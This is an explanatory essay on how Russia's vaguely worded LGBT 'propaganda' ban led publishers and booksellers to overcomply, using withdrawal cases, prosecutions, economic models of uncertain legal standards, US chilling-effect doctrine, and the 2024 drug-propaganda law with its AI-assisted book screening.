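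Cancelled premieres are more visible, though their causes can be hard to establish. According to Meduza's *Families are the most vulnerable* (2021), festival organisers called off the Moscow premiere of *Silent Voice*, a French film about a gay martial arts fighter who fled Chechnya. The ban did not yet cover adults. A film about fleeing Chechnya carried other dangers, so the propaganda law may have had little to do with the decision.

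Ficbook, a free site for amateur fiction, is a better-documented case. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Censory overload* describes how Roskomnadzor ordered it, after the 2022 amendments, to remove stories about same-sex relationships. The site did less than the regulator had demanded: it tightened its age checks, hid the stories from its search engine, disabled LGBT tags and warned its authors. Many authors then deleted their texts or restricted access to them, in some cases going further than the site had asked. Stories about queer relationships remain on Ficbook, including *Pioneer Summer*, a novel about two boys in a Soviet summer camp whose print edition became a bestseller.

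### Books withdrawn from sale

The book trade had feared much worse. In November 2022, Eksmo's president, Oleg Novikov, said that the bill endangered up to half of the books sold in Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian publishers warn of mass book removal risk* (2022). His examples included a biography of Tchaikovsky and almost everything by the novelist Viktor Pelevin. Novikov was criticising the bill, so he had a motive to choose a high figure. Still, as the law came in, the country's largest bookshop chain, Chitai-Gorod, and the Moscow bookseller Respublika withdrew all their books about "non-traditional relations", according to the Portuguese broadcaster RTP Madeira, which relied on Novaya Gazeta Europe.

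The best-known list of withdrawn books has 252 titles, including Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, Dostoevsky's unfinished *Netochka Nezvanova* and Stephen King's *It*. Sber, the company behind the online marketplace Megamarket, said that booksellers had compiled the list in December 2022 because of the new law, and that Megamarket had hidden the titles from its site. The Insider's *In Putin's bad book*, an account of censorship in Russian publishing, instead dates the withdrawal to February 2024, the month the journalist Alexander Plyushchev published the list. Sber's statement, quoted in Meduza's *Russia's Sber confirms list of over 250 books removed from online marketplace* (2024), does not mention a court ruling on any of the books.

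The list seems to have begun as a complaint about vague wording. Artyom Sokolov, president of the trade association that organised it, said booksellers wanted to show which books could fall under the law "if detailed criteria were not developed". Alexander Khinshtein, a deputy who helped to draft the law, replied that the list was a "collection of the sector's fears" and that the fears had proved groundless. The Moscow Times' *Russian Booksellers Remove Potentially Banned Books* (2024) reports both remarks. It also reports an unattributed analysis that found 180 of the 252 titles missing from Megamarket and about half missing from its rivals Wildberries and Ozon. Some may have been out of stock. Meduza's readers found *Dorian Gray* still on sale at Megamarket.

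In April 2024 three more novels, by James Baldwin, Michael Cunningham and Vladimir Sorokin, disappeared from shops. According to France 24's *Russia's book police* (2024), this followed a recommendation from a new expert council. The council belongs to the Russian Book Union, a trade body, and is not a court.

Agentstvo, a Russian news outlet, counted about 600 titles withdrawn "for censorship reasons" since 2022, according to The Insider. The count isn't limited to LGBT content, so some of the books were probably withdrawn over other subjects. Agentstvo also counted 153 titles withdrawn after several publishers were arrested in May 2025. Publishers initiated most of these withdrawals and retailers the rest. The books included works by Fredrik Backman and Ursula K. Le Guin, and 26 titles from a single imprint, Elena Shubina Editorial. The main reason was a "positive portrayal of LGBT ideas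 or the presence of LGBT-themed episodes". Withdrawing a book merely because it contains an LGBT-themed episode goes beyond Article 6.21, since such an episode need not promote anything.

*A dark chapter*, Mesropov's review of Russian publishing in 2025, mentions a far bigger withdrawal. That December, the e-book seller LitRes withdrew 4,500 titles and said it was unsure "how to label this content". Labelling was a central requirement of the new rules on drugs in books, so most of the 4,500 probably shouldn't be counted as effects of the LGBT ban.

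Shops often decide what to remove based on fines imposed on other shops. An employee of an independent bookshop told The Insider that the shop had removed Olivia Laing's *Everybody* and Susan Sontag's *On Women* after a court fined another shop over them. It also removed every book from Kolonna, a small publisher of avant-garde fiction. The employee believed that some Kolonna titles definitely could not be sold, but "just in case, we removed everything". By the employee's account, the shop overcomplied, even if the law did forbid some of the books.

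### Withdrawals that followed official action

Other withdrawals were forced. In July 2025 a Moscow court fined the bookshop Falanster 800,000 roubles and its founder, Boris Kupriyanov, 100,000. JURIST's *Russia bookstore fined for LGBTQA+ 'propaganda' by selling books* (2025) lists five of the books, including a comic about fencers and Per Faxneld's *Satanic Feminism*. The publisher of Faxneld's book asked shops to withdraw it the following month. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Yet another Russian publishing house to face charges of promoting LGBT propaganda* (2025), the publisher was responding to a demand from prosecutors, who had opened a case against it. Russian courts treated the book as unlawful, so withdrawing it wasn't overcompliance, whether or not the ruling was right.

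Even a careful seller can be fined. In March 2026 Artem Faustov, co-founder of the St Petersburg bookshop Vse Svobodny, was fined 50,000 roubles for selling Backman's *Beartown*, although experts for the Russian Book Union had found nothing forbidden in it. Staff told The Insider that they had taken the novel off sale in December, after news of a fine against Chitai-Gorod, but that a customer had managed to buy a copy and then reported the shop. The case makes the removal of Kolonna's whole catalogue look less excessive, since neither a favourable expert review nor a prompt withdrawal protected Faustov.

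### Books changed before publication

Publishers also keep books on sale by removing parts of them. In the most drastic example, AST, a publisher in the same group as Eksmo, blacked out passages in a biography of the Italian film director Pier Paolo Pasolini. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that these passages make up 20 per cent of the text and are mostly about Pasolini's homosexuality. AST said it made the cuts to comply with the law. No court had asked to see the passages, and a biography of a dead man seems like a fair candidate for the exemption for historical and artistic material.

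Smaller cuts can be harder to defend as obedience to the law. In a Russian edition of Simone de Beauvoir's book on old age, the publisher Ad Marginem hid part of a sentence describing how, in a comedy by the Roman playwright Plautus, an old man expects to find a girl in bed but finds a man. Ad Marginem also blacked out a reference to a boy's crush on a teacher in a story by Sontag. It is hard to see either passage as an attempt to persuade anybody.

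An editor of popular fiction, whom The Insider calls Anna, said one large company's rules tightened over about two years. At first a book could have a gay character as long as he was not the main one. Later he also had to be unsympathetic, and in one novel the heroine's gay friend became a man who pursues older women. Eventually the company banned almost any mention of gay people, including jokes and insults. This last rule is much clearer than Article 6.21, so staff no longer had to guess what the legislature meant. But it is also much broader, since a hostile remark about gay people can't easily be propaganda in their favour.

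Cuts vary between publishers and even between books. A translator of Japanese fiction told The Insider that one detective novel had kept an entire scene in a gay bar. Other books never appear. The publisher of Roxy Dunn's *As Young As This* dropped the novel when the rights holder refused to allow cuts, although the cover was finished and publicity had begun. A count of titles removed from shops would miss that novel and any that publishers decided not to translate.

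### The publishers' case

On 14 May 2025, the publisher Eksmo sent its trading partners a list of 50 titles to destroy or return. The next day, police arrested eleven of its current and former employees, according to Publishers Weekly's *Russia Arrests Publishers, Accuses Them of Distributing LGBT Propaganda* (2025). Most worked or had worked for Popcorn Books, a publisher of young adult and queer fiction that Eksmo's group bought in 2022. Popcorn Books' best-known title was *Pioneer Summer*.

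Investigators charged three people with organising the activities of an extremist organisation. Dmitry Protopopov headed Popcorn Books and a sister company, Individuum. Pavel Ivanov had been Popcorn's sales director, and Artyom Vakhlyayev had headed sales at Eksmo. The "organisation" was the international LGBT movement, which the Supreme Court had outlawed in 2023. Mesropov says prosecutors had not normally brought felony cases over LGBT propaganda before. All three spent about a year under house arrest.

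Popcorn Books announced its closure in January 2026, and within days some of its staff had started a new publisher, Soda Press. The investigation then reached the parent company, Eksmo. Yuzefovich (2026) writes in *Kremlin's Wartime Censorship Could Prove Fatal for Russia's Beleaguered Book Industry* that the three defendants gave evidence against senior managers, and that investigators searched Eksmo and briefly detained its director, Yevgeny Kapyev.

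Ivanov was the first to be sentenced, receiving a four-year suspended sentence after a plea agreement. He told the court that he had "fully exposed" Eksmo's employees and had always been in favour of censoring books. Vakhlyayev received the same sentence in early July. Protopopov received a suspended sentence on 7 August, according to The Moscow Times' *Former Popcorn Books Publisher Receives Suspended Sentence in LGBTQ+ 'Extremism' Trial* (2026). The wider case was still open in August. On 28 September, Individuum announced that it was closing too. Its editor-in-chief, Alexey Kiselev, gave no reason but called the ending "sudden but not unexpected", according to Meduza's *Russian publisher Individuum shuts down following queer literature crackdown* (2026).

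These verdicts concerned participation in an extremist organisation, so they did not settle whether the 153 withdrawn titles were lawful under Article 6.21. The risk of this more serious charge probably makes publishers more cautious, because a lawyer's opinion that a book is not propaganda may be no defence against it.

Eksmo's group now checks each book against ten criteria before publication. Novikov said it had carried out about 20,000 internal reviews, some with the help of AI, and had sent 600 books to outside experts. These company figures cover drugs and other banned subjects as well as LGBT themes, and they don't include the number of books that reviewers changed or rejected. The Insider's *Russia's largest publishing group Eksmo-AST fires employees* also reports that the group dismissed staff who were unwilling to apply the new requirements.

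### Wording, penalties and print runs

Total print runs are a poor guide to the ban's effects. Russia printed 57.3 million books and brochures in the first quarter of 2026, 26 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but people in the industry quoted in Meduza's *Russia's book print runs fell 26% in the first quarter of 2026* blamed taxes, inflation, falling incomes and a low birth rate. In 2024, the first full year after the "extremist" ruling, the number of copies rose by 10 per cent, according to Fakti's *Pushkin or mysticism* (2025). The 600 withdrawn titles are also few compared with the 96,344 that Russian publishers issued in 2023 alone, according to an industry report on unkniga.ru. Censorship does add to publishers' economic trouble. Yuzefovich notes that they now apply less often for a reduced rate of VAT because an application might draw official attention to the book.

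The dates of the withdrawals are more useful. The main wording of the ban stayed the same after 2013, while its reach and penalties grew.

| Period | Audience covered | Punishment | Documented effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 to November 2022 | Minors | Fines of up to 1 million roubles, or suspension of business | Psychologists avoid the subject, and support groups exclude teenagers |
| December 2022 to November 2023 | Everyone | Fines of up to 5 million roubles | Bookshop chains clear their shelves, and Megamarket hides titles from the list of 252 |
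| December 2023 to April 2025 | Everyone | The same fines, plus possible prison for "extremism" | Three novels disappear on the advice of an expert council |
| Since May 2025 | Everyone | The same, with the first felony charges against publishers | Publishers and shops withdraw 153 titles, and two publishers close |

Psychologists censored themselves in the first period, although an individual who broke the ban offline risked only a small fine. Vague wording can therefore chill speech even when the statute sets no severe penalties. But the law also exposed people to dangers besides the fine. Anti-gay groups used it in campaigns to get teachers dismissed, and psychologists told Human Rights Watch about adults who posed as troubled teenagers to trap them. Someone with a career to lose might stay silent to avoid an accusation, even if the fine is small.

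Bookshops changed their behaviour mainly in December 2022. Berkhead and Smirnov (2023), writing in The Moscow Times, report that repression had previously affected shops and libraries less, and that booksellers were confused about which titles they could legally display. The "extremist" ruling can't explain this first wave because it came almost a year later. Vague wording can't fully explain it either, since the wording was already nine years old. Russia extended the ban to adults and raised the fines at the same time, in the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. Moscow libraries were also hiding books by critics of the war and by writers the state had labelled "foreign agents", according to Meduza's *Moscow libraries pull LGBT-themed and 'foreign agent' authored books* (2022).

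May 2025 offers the best test of enforcement, because neither the central wording nor the maximum penalties had just changed. The change was that the authorities used the most serious charge against people who sold novels, and a wave of withdrawals followed. The test is imperfect because Eksmo sent out its list of 50 titles the day before the arrests, as a precaution according to Publishers Weekly. The company was therefore already nervous and may have known that something was coming.

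The punishments explain the timing of the withdrawals better than the law's wording does, but the wording helps to explain why the withdrawals spread so far. If the law had banned a list of named books, a frightened bookseller would have checked the stock more carefully and had no reason to remove Kolonna's other titles. When a former culture minister proposed in 2025 that Russia bring back official censorship, some people sympathised, arguing that clear formal rules would at least help booksellers and publishers avoid needless risks. Mesropov reports that others mocked the idea.

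Some evidence suggests that overcompliance has causes other than vague wording. Russian law allows shops to sell books by "foreign agents" in special packaging, which is a fairly clear rule compared with Article 6.21. The Insider reports that some sellers have removed those books anyway. Fear of hostile officials can evidently cause overcompliance even when the rule is easy to understand. Russia has never combined a clearly worded LGBT ban with the present penalties, so nobody can say how many of the 600 titles would have stayed on sale if the legislature had defined its terms.

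## Why would undefined wording make people hold back more than a rule requires?

Legal scholars and economists have explained why unclear rules often make people more cautious than the rules require. The effect needs explaining because a bookseller who doesn't know where the legal limit lies might find it laxer than expected just as easily as stricter, and the two possibilities could cancel out. Researchers have also found conditions under which unclear wording leads people to ignore a rule they would otherwise have obeyed.

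### Fear of a wrong decision

The usual starting point is *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), which begins from the fact that courts make mistakes. Even people who are sure their conduct is lawful must, if they are rational, allow for a judge who decides otherwise. The result is "a fear that lawful conduct may nonetheless be punished". For Schauer, an American legal theorist, the harm was that this fear deters speech the law protects. He did not object to deterrence as such, since a law against libel is supposed to deter libel.

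On this account, vague wording is only one reason people hold back. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual statement. Although "true" is not an especially vague word, the justices thought critics might keep quiet even about things they knew to be true, because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

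Justice Elena Kagan made a similar point in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about violent threats. Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect* quotes her list of three things a speaker might fear: misjudging whether a statement is a threat, the legal system making the same mistake, and legal costs whatever the outcome. A clearer definition helps most with the first. It may ease the other two a little, because clear cases are quicker to decide, but a bookseller who expects a hostile judge will still be afraid.

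Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, doubts that people reason in this way. Psychologists have found that people often don't weigh costs against benefits and seldom know the law well enough for it to affect their choices. Penney thinks that people who feel threatened conform to what they take to be the prevailing norms, and do so more readily when the threat is personal. That seems to explain why a Russian psychologist covered a bookshelf before each consultation better than any calculation about a fine of 5,000 roubles. It is less convincing for a large publisher with lawyers and accountants, which is closer to the kind of actor economists have in mind.

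### Two opposite incentives

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, works out the mathematics for businesses that maximise their average profit. Calfee and Craswell published an article on the same problem, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, in 1986.

One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. Running more trains or spending less on spark arresters earns the railway more money but burns more crops. The law requires "reasonable" care, and the railway has to choose its level of risk before it knows what a court will consider reasonable.

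Call the level of risk x, the railway's gain B(x) and the harm to its neighbours L(x). Let F(x) be the probability that the court's limit turns out to be lower than x, in which case the railway pays for all the harm. Its expected profit is B(x) − F(x)L(x). The best level for society, x*, is the point at which a little more risk would cost the neighbours exactly as much as it earned the railway. Whether the railway wants to go past that point depends on whether this expression is positive or negative:

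[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

The dash means the rate at which a quantity rises as x rises. The first half reflects the chance that the railway will avoid paying. Since the neighbours may end up bearing the extra damage, the railway is tempted to take too much risk. The second half reflects the benefit of cutting the risk slightly, which lowers the railway's chance of having to pay the entire bill, L(x*). If the second half is larger, the expression is negative and the railway overcomplies. Calfee and Craswell give a case in which this is likely even though courts are as prone to be too strict as too lenient.

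People feel pressure to overcomply because the penalty jumps as soon as they break the law. If courts penalized people only for the harm beyond what the law allows, a slight breach would bring almost no penalty, and uncertainty could lead only to undercompliance. Penalties for forbidden speech usually do jump, and Article 6.21 sets a minimum fine for even the slightest breach.

Calfee and Craswell suggest two remedies that don't require clearer wording. A court can reduce the penalty, and they calculate that damages should be lower than the harm done where uncertainty causes overcompliance. Or the legislature can make the official standard more lenient, which will usually make people somewhat less cautious.

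### A publisher who doesn't know the limit

Suppose a publisher is deciding how explicit to make a novel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Explicitness sells, so a level of x brings a gain of 10x. If x exceeds the legal limit, the publisher pays a penalty D. The publisher cares only about the average result.

If the limit is known to be 0.6, the publisher stops there and gains 6. Going to 1 would bring in 10 minus the penalty, D, which leaves −2 if D is 12 and 4 if D is 6, so the publisher does better by obeying in both cases.

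Now suppose the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, so the average is still 0.6. Within that range the chance of exceeding the limit is (x − 0.2)/0.8, so the expected payoff is 10x − D(x − 0.2)/0.8. Each additional 0.1 of explicitness adds 1 to the payoff before penalties and raises the chance of a penalty by 12.5 percentage points. With D at 12, the expected penalty rises by 1.5, so the publisher cuts back to 0.2. With D at 6, it rises by only 0.75, so the publisher goes to 1 and accepts that a penalty is certain.

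| Rule and penalty | Payoff at 0.2 | Payoff at 0.6 | Payoff at 1 | Publisher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit known to be 0.6, D = 12 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Limit known to be 0.6, D = 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Limit anywhere from 0.2 to 1, D = 12 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Limit anywhere from 0.2 to 1, D = 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The publisher would gain 8 by moving from 0.2, the highest level sure to be lawful, to 1, so it stays at 0.2 only if the penalty is more than 8. If the penalty is lower, it ignores the rule, even though a penalty of 6 was enough to enforce the clear limit. Vagueness therefore causes overcompliance only when penalties are large relative to the gain from speaking. This fits the Russian book trade, where mass withdrawals began only after the legislature had widened the ban and raised the fines.

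Real publishers would respond less abruptly. If each additional explicit scene added less to sales than the one before, a publisher would cut back gradually. A risk-averse publisher would cut back at a lower penalty. Weak enforcement has the opposite effect. If the authorities catch only half of all offenders, a penalty of 12 deters no more than a penalty of 6 that is certain to be imposed. The same arithmetic applies, even if no one feels afraid, wherever one kind of mistake is penalized more heavily than another, which can be true of a language model's training.

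Vagueness also costs the publisher money. With D at 12, the best available payoff falls from 6 to 2 when the limit becomes uncertain. The publisher would do better under a clear limit of 0.3, half the original, because it could then safely earn 3. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large companies accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they add the condition that greater uncertainty harms firms when bigger breaches are more likely to attract enforcement.

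### Bookshops, websites and other carriers

A bookshop can incur the same penalty as the publisher, but it earns much less from any one book. Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, uses a term from earlier legal scholarship, "collateral censorship", for cases where a private intermediary suppresses other people's speech to avoid liability for it. Authors also censor themselves under threat of liability, but Wu explains that intermediaries suppress more than the authors would have because they gain less from the speech.

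Someone who writes a hostile restaurant review may want a reputation as a critic, or revenge, or simply to be heard. The website that carries it gets none of these rewards, and losing one review would hardly change any advertising income it earns. The website also has a harder time judging the risk. The reviewer knows whether the soup was cold, while the website would have to find out, and do so quickly for thousands of other reviews. Michael Meyerson, a legal scholar whom Wu quotes, wrote that it "does not have to get very cold" to chill the distribution of someone else's words.

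Suppose a bookshop faces the same uncertain limit and penalty of 6 as the publisher, but gains only 2x from stocking a novel of explicitness x. For the bookshop, going above 0.2 isn't worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 1.6, so it stocks nothing more explicit than 0.2. The publisher still goes to 1, and so prints a novel that shops like this one won't sell. Under a clear limit of 0.6, the bookshop would have stocked books up to that limit.

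Some of the speech lost in this way is unusually valuable. On a message board about finance, the posts most likely to bring a lawsuit are accusations of corporate wrongdoing, and the true ones are useful to the public. Making the operator liable only after a complaint may not help, since the easiest response to a complaint is to delete the post. Wu cites a study of copyright complaints by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter, in which more than 30 per cent raised substantive legal questions, though this figure doesn't measure how many lawful items the recipients took down.

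In 1996 the US Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gave websites broad immunity for what their users post. Courts have held that the immunity continues even after someone complains. Its critics argue that a website that deletes too much will lose customers, or that removing defamation and harassment justifies losing some speech. Wu doubts that customers would leave, because they often have few alternatives and little idea of what a site has removed. But Wu doesn't want immunity for everyone who passes material on. Wu thinks a blogger who repeats a rumour should be liable as a speaker, because the blogger has a speaker's reasons for repeating it.

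### What people do under unclear rules

Direct evidence about vague speech laws is thin. Penney quotes a review that called studies of chilling effects "scarce and scattered", and many of the studies Penney lists concern surveillance. In a 2013 survey for the writers' organisation PEN America, 28 per cent of writers said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. A year later, the Pew Research Center found that 86 per cent of Americans it surveyed would discuss the US government's surveillance programmes in person, while 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users would post about them. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither varied the wording of a rule. Pew's respondents may also have worried more about quarrelling with acquaintances than about the state.

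Laboratory experiments have tested how people respond to vague rules, though not rules about speech. In *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016) tested whether legal uncertainty discourages socially desirable behaviour, as lawyers tend to assume, or can encourage it, as some economists have suggested. Participants chose a level of activity without knowing exactly where the permitted threshold lay, and the researchers changed how much that threshold could vary. Participants overcomplied only when the uncertainty was small, choosing less than the best level of activity. As the uncertainty grew, they chose more than the best level.

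The publisher would behave in much the same way. If the penalty stays at 6 but the limit could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the publisher retreats to 0.5, for a payoff of 5, because going to 1 would leave only 4. If the range widens to between 0.2 and 1, the publisher stops trying to comply and goes to 1. However, Hoeppner and Lyhs also found that even minimal variation made individual choices erratic, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

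Most Russian publishers don't flout Article 6.21, presumably because they face the threat of closure and, more recently, prison. On this evidence alone, one might expect them to flout it, because the rule is extremely uncertain.

Larger experiments have found undercompliance too. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, tested 3,226 American online workers, with money at stake. Making a rule ambiguous substantially reduced compliance, as did seeing somebody else bend or break it. Seeing somebody obey it made no difference. Ambiguity and a bad example together had about the same effect as either alone. Further experiments suggested a reason: people disapprove less of bending an ambiguous rule.

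Ambiguity gave these participants an excuse, but an excuse helps only if the people enforcing the rule might accept it. A bookseller can't count on that from a prosecutor who thinks an entire website is propaganda. The results are probably a better guide to how people treat unclear rules with mild penalties, such as a website's terms of use.

Other people's attitudes also mattered in the experiments Feldman and Harel (2008) reported in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*. Precise rules and open standards differed in their effects on compliance only when participants had information about social norms. This gives some support to Penney's view that conformity matters at least as much as calculation.

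*Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018) tested how well people do a job when the instructions are vague. Participants could edit a text more or less thoroughly and in several ways, so the researchers could measure obedience and quality separately. Specific instructions led to better performance than a vague standard in this task, where people needed guidance. A content moderator who is trying to apply a policy correctly is in a similar position. A publisher, however, is looking for a way to avoid the penalty rather than for guidance on how to edit well.

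### The case for open wording

Precise wording has drawbacks, or legislatures would have little reason to write anything else. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic analysis of the choice between precise and vague wording. In Kaplow's terms, a rule's content is decided before people act, while a standard's content is decided afterwards, by the judge who applies it. "Close the bar by eleven" is a rule, while "Do not disturb the neighbours late at night" is a standard, because nobody has decided in advance what counts as disturbing them.

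Rules usually take more work to write than standards, since somebody has to think through the cases beforehand. But standards take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a judge will decide, and the judge then has to decide it. A rule makes sense for a question that comes up thousands of times a day, while drafting one for rare and varied situations may never be worth the effort.

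Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can be a single number or fill forty pages. A long law full of undefined terms can still leave judges to decide most of what it means, so adding words to a vague law doesn't necessarily turn it into a rule.

A precise rule can be both too narrow and too broad. If an online forum bans twenty specific insults, its users will soon misspell them or invent new ones, and the forum will have to keep extending the list. The list also blocks a historian who quotes one of the insults to explain where it came from. A ban on "abusing other members" would handle both cases better.

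Drafters also can't foresee every harm. A 1990 list of fraud methods would have included forged signatures and false letterheads, but probably not a phone call using a clone of a daughter's voice. A ban on deceiving people for money covers that call without amendment.

A little uncertainty can be useful where people would otherwise do as much as the law allows. For example, few people would object if a factory discharged slightly less poison than the legal limit because it wasn't sure what the limit was.

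### Where the case fails for speech

Calfee and Craswell's model includes harm to other people from the regulated activity, but no benefit to them. That is reasonable for sparks and pollution, but as Wu points out, readers often get as much from a book as its author does, or more. Little of that value returns to the author, so a publisher weighing its own gain against a penalty leaves out the readers' gain. A penalty that would produce the right amount of caution in a railway would therefore produce too much in a publisher.

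Courts also need cases to clarify a vague standard. Judges can give meaning to "reasonable care" because accidents keep happening and victims keep suing. If publishers withdraw every doubtful novel, judges see only the books that prosecutors have picked out. Publishers learn from each fine what else to avoid, but no court can rule that a novel was lawful if nobody dared to publish it, so the standard may stay vague indefinitely.

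In a 1974 article that Penney quotes, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner considered vague criminal statutes against conduct closely related to the expression of ideas. If such a statute might apply to ideas themselves, they wrote, expressing them carries "an expected punishment cost".

Human rights lawyers reach much the same view by starting from the speaker's vulnerability. Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a Columbia University project, lists vague restrictions, excessive costs and disproportionate penalties as causes of the chilling effect. It quotes the European Court of Human Rights, which said in *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* that thoughts and opinions on public matters are "of a vulnerable nature", so even the possibility of interference is a concern.

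### How American courts draw the line

American courts accept open-ended wording in many fields but are stricter about it when a law affects speech. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, gives two reasons why any criminal law can be unconstitutionally vague. It is unfair to punish people who couldn't tell what was forbidden, and officials can use an unclear law selectively against people they dislike. Vague laws that affect speech can also lead people to censor themselves, so the U.S. Supreme Court allows regulation of speech "only with narrow specificity".

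Someone who challenges a vague speech law doesn't have to show that it has kept anybody quiet. Courts treat the risk of silencing people as inherent in the wording and can strike down the whole law. Under the separate overbreadth doctrine, even a defendant whose own speech deserved punishment can argue that the law violates other people's rights. This partly makes up for the absence of challenges from people who stayed silent.

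The vagueness doctrine doesn't require perfect clarity, and Rockford's noise ordinance survived it on a narrow reading. Courts can also protect people who misjudge a definition without changing the definition itself. Since *Sullivan*, a public official suing for libel has had to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This makes an honest mistake much less risky, so speakers have less reason to stay well short of the limit. Russia's Constitutional Court also made intention a condition of punishment, with little effect in the lower courts. The effect of such requirements in the United States is also uncertain. The legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, whom Penney cites, reviewed the research and case law and called the empirical basis for claims about chilling effects "flimsy".

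Outside these doctrines, American courts have been inconsistent about chill. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said Army surveillance had inhibited their political activity, because a "subjective chill" was not enough to bring a case. But in *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it allowed an elected official who wanted to show three foreign films to challenge the government's description of them as "political propaganda", since the label threatened his reputation and chances of re-election. In 2021 the Court struck down, six to three, a California rule requiring charities to give the state lists of their major donors. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, objecting that the majority had not required the charities to show any actual burden.

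*Chill* proposes a clearer test and argues that courts should more readily strike down entire laws that chill speech. It would apply this approach to state laws against teaching critical race theory, which examines racism in law and institutions. It also argues that the courts' unpredictability chills some speech, because a speaker deciding whether to challenge a vague law can't tell whether a judge will hear the case.

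## What happened when Russian publishers used AI to apply a vague ban?

Russian publishers have begun using AI to search books for forbidden content. Most of the mistakes journalists have reported involve a ban on drug "propaganda", which parliament redefined in 2024. The publisher Eksmo also uses its software to look for LGBT themes. The drug ban has a much longer definition than Article 6.21, an exception for art and a cut-off date for older works, so publishers had more guidance on drugs than they had ever had on gay characters.

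### The law on drug "propaganda"

Russia had long banned drug propaganda, and courts had used the ban against songs, before the State Duma passed three bills on the subject in July 2024. Kulish's *Усилена уголовная ответственность за пропаганду наркотических средств*, a prosecutor's note on the new criminal offence, lists six kinds of information that now count as propaganda. A lawyer quoted in Memorial Centre's *Russia to toughen penalties for ‘Drug Propaganda’* (2024) explains which of them a novel may contain.

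| Information about | Can a novel include it, with a warning label? |
|---|---|
| Ways of making, storing, moving, selling, obtaining or using drugs | Yes, if it is integral to the artistic concept and the genre justifies it |
| Ways of obtaining, storing, moving or growing drug plants | Yes, on the same condition |
| The permissibility, attractiveness or necessity of illegal drug use | No |
| Any advantages of illegal use | No |
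| The medical use of drugs that suppress the will or harm health | Apparently not |
| Other illegal acts with drugs, if the text justifies them or presents them as normal | Apparently not |

The exception covers the clearest part of the definition. Most readers could agree on whether a page explains how to grow cannabis, and a label makes that page lawful in a novel. The exception doesn't cover "attractiveness" and "advantages", which are as vague as anything in Article 6.21. Memorial Centre's lawyer imagines Sherlock Holmes telling Watson that drugs damage health but stimulate the mind. If a court took this as information about the advantages of drugs, *The Sign of the Four* would have to be banned.

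Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chairs the Duma's committee on legislation, described the exception more generously. According to Interfax's *Russian Duma passes bills banning propaganda of narcotic drugs* (2024), he told journalists that a work would not count as propaganda if the mention of drugs was integral to its artistic concept. He did not distinguish between describing drugs and praising them, so a publisher who relied on his summary could still break the law.

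The law's definition doesn't cover every mention of drugs, though news reports often say that any mention needs a label. For example, a detective who remarks that the dead man was an addict has not told anyone how to make, buy or take a drug. But the phrase "ways of using" could cover a great deal. A character who smokes opium in a pipe arguably shows the reader one such way. A cautious publisher could therefore label nearly every mention, even though the law doesn't require it.

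Works made public before 1 August 1990 don't need a label, though on Memorial Centre's reading they still may not praise drug use. The wider definition took effect on 1 September 2025, and the labelling duty followed on 1 March 2026, after a postponement. (An explainer, Meduza's *Russia redefines ‘drug propaganda’ and enforces ‘traditional values’* (2026), dates both changes to March.)

Fines for breaking the law range from 2,000 to 1.5 million roubles. The maximum penalty for distributing a work without the required label is 600,000 roubles plus confiscation of the stock, according to *Ответственность несовершеннолетних в сфере незаконного оборота наркотических средств*, a Russian leaflet on drug offences. After two administrative penalties within a year, a person can be prosecuted for drug propaganda online and face up to two years in prison.

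### LitRes withdraws 4,500 titles

By December 2025, three months before the labelling duty began, the e-book seller LitRes had made about 4,500 titles unavailable in Russia and flagged roughly 400 more as risky. Its general director, Sergey Anuryev, called this a precaution. He said many of the withdrawn titles did not directly break the law and that he did not expect a "wave of fines", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s leading digital publishing platform removes thousands of book titles from sale*.

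By its own director's account, LitRes overcomplied, even though it did not expect the authorities to be especially aggressive. One likely reason is that it had little to lose, since the withdrawn titles made up about half of one per cent of its catalogue of more than 875,000 e-books and audiobooks. A catalogue that large also gives a seller many chances to receive two penalties in a year.

The withdrawal shows how the trade responded to the law rather than what its software did, because Anuryev is not reported to have said that AI chose the titles. The music industry responded similarly. In August 2025, labels and streaming services were already asking artists to delete or re-record tracks that mentioned drugs, and in the weeks before March 2026 rappers hurried to rewrite their lyrics.

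### The state's program and Eksmo's system

In September 2025, Vladimir Grigoryev, an official at the Digital Development Ministry, told the Moscow International Book Fair that the government was developing its own program to check books for drug propaganda. Meduza's *Russian authorities create AI tool to censor books for ‘drug propaganda’* reports that the ministry hoped to finish it with Roskomnadzor by the end of October. A worried publisher would run a book through the program before publication, then consult an editor about anything it found.

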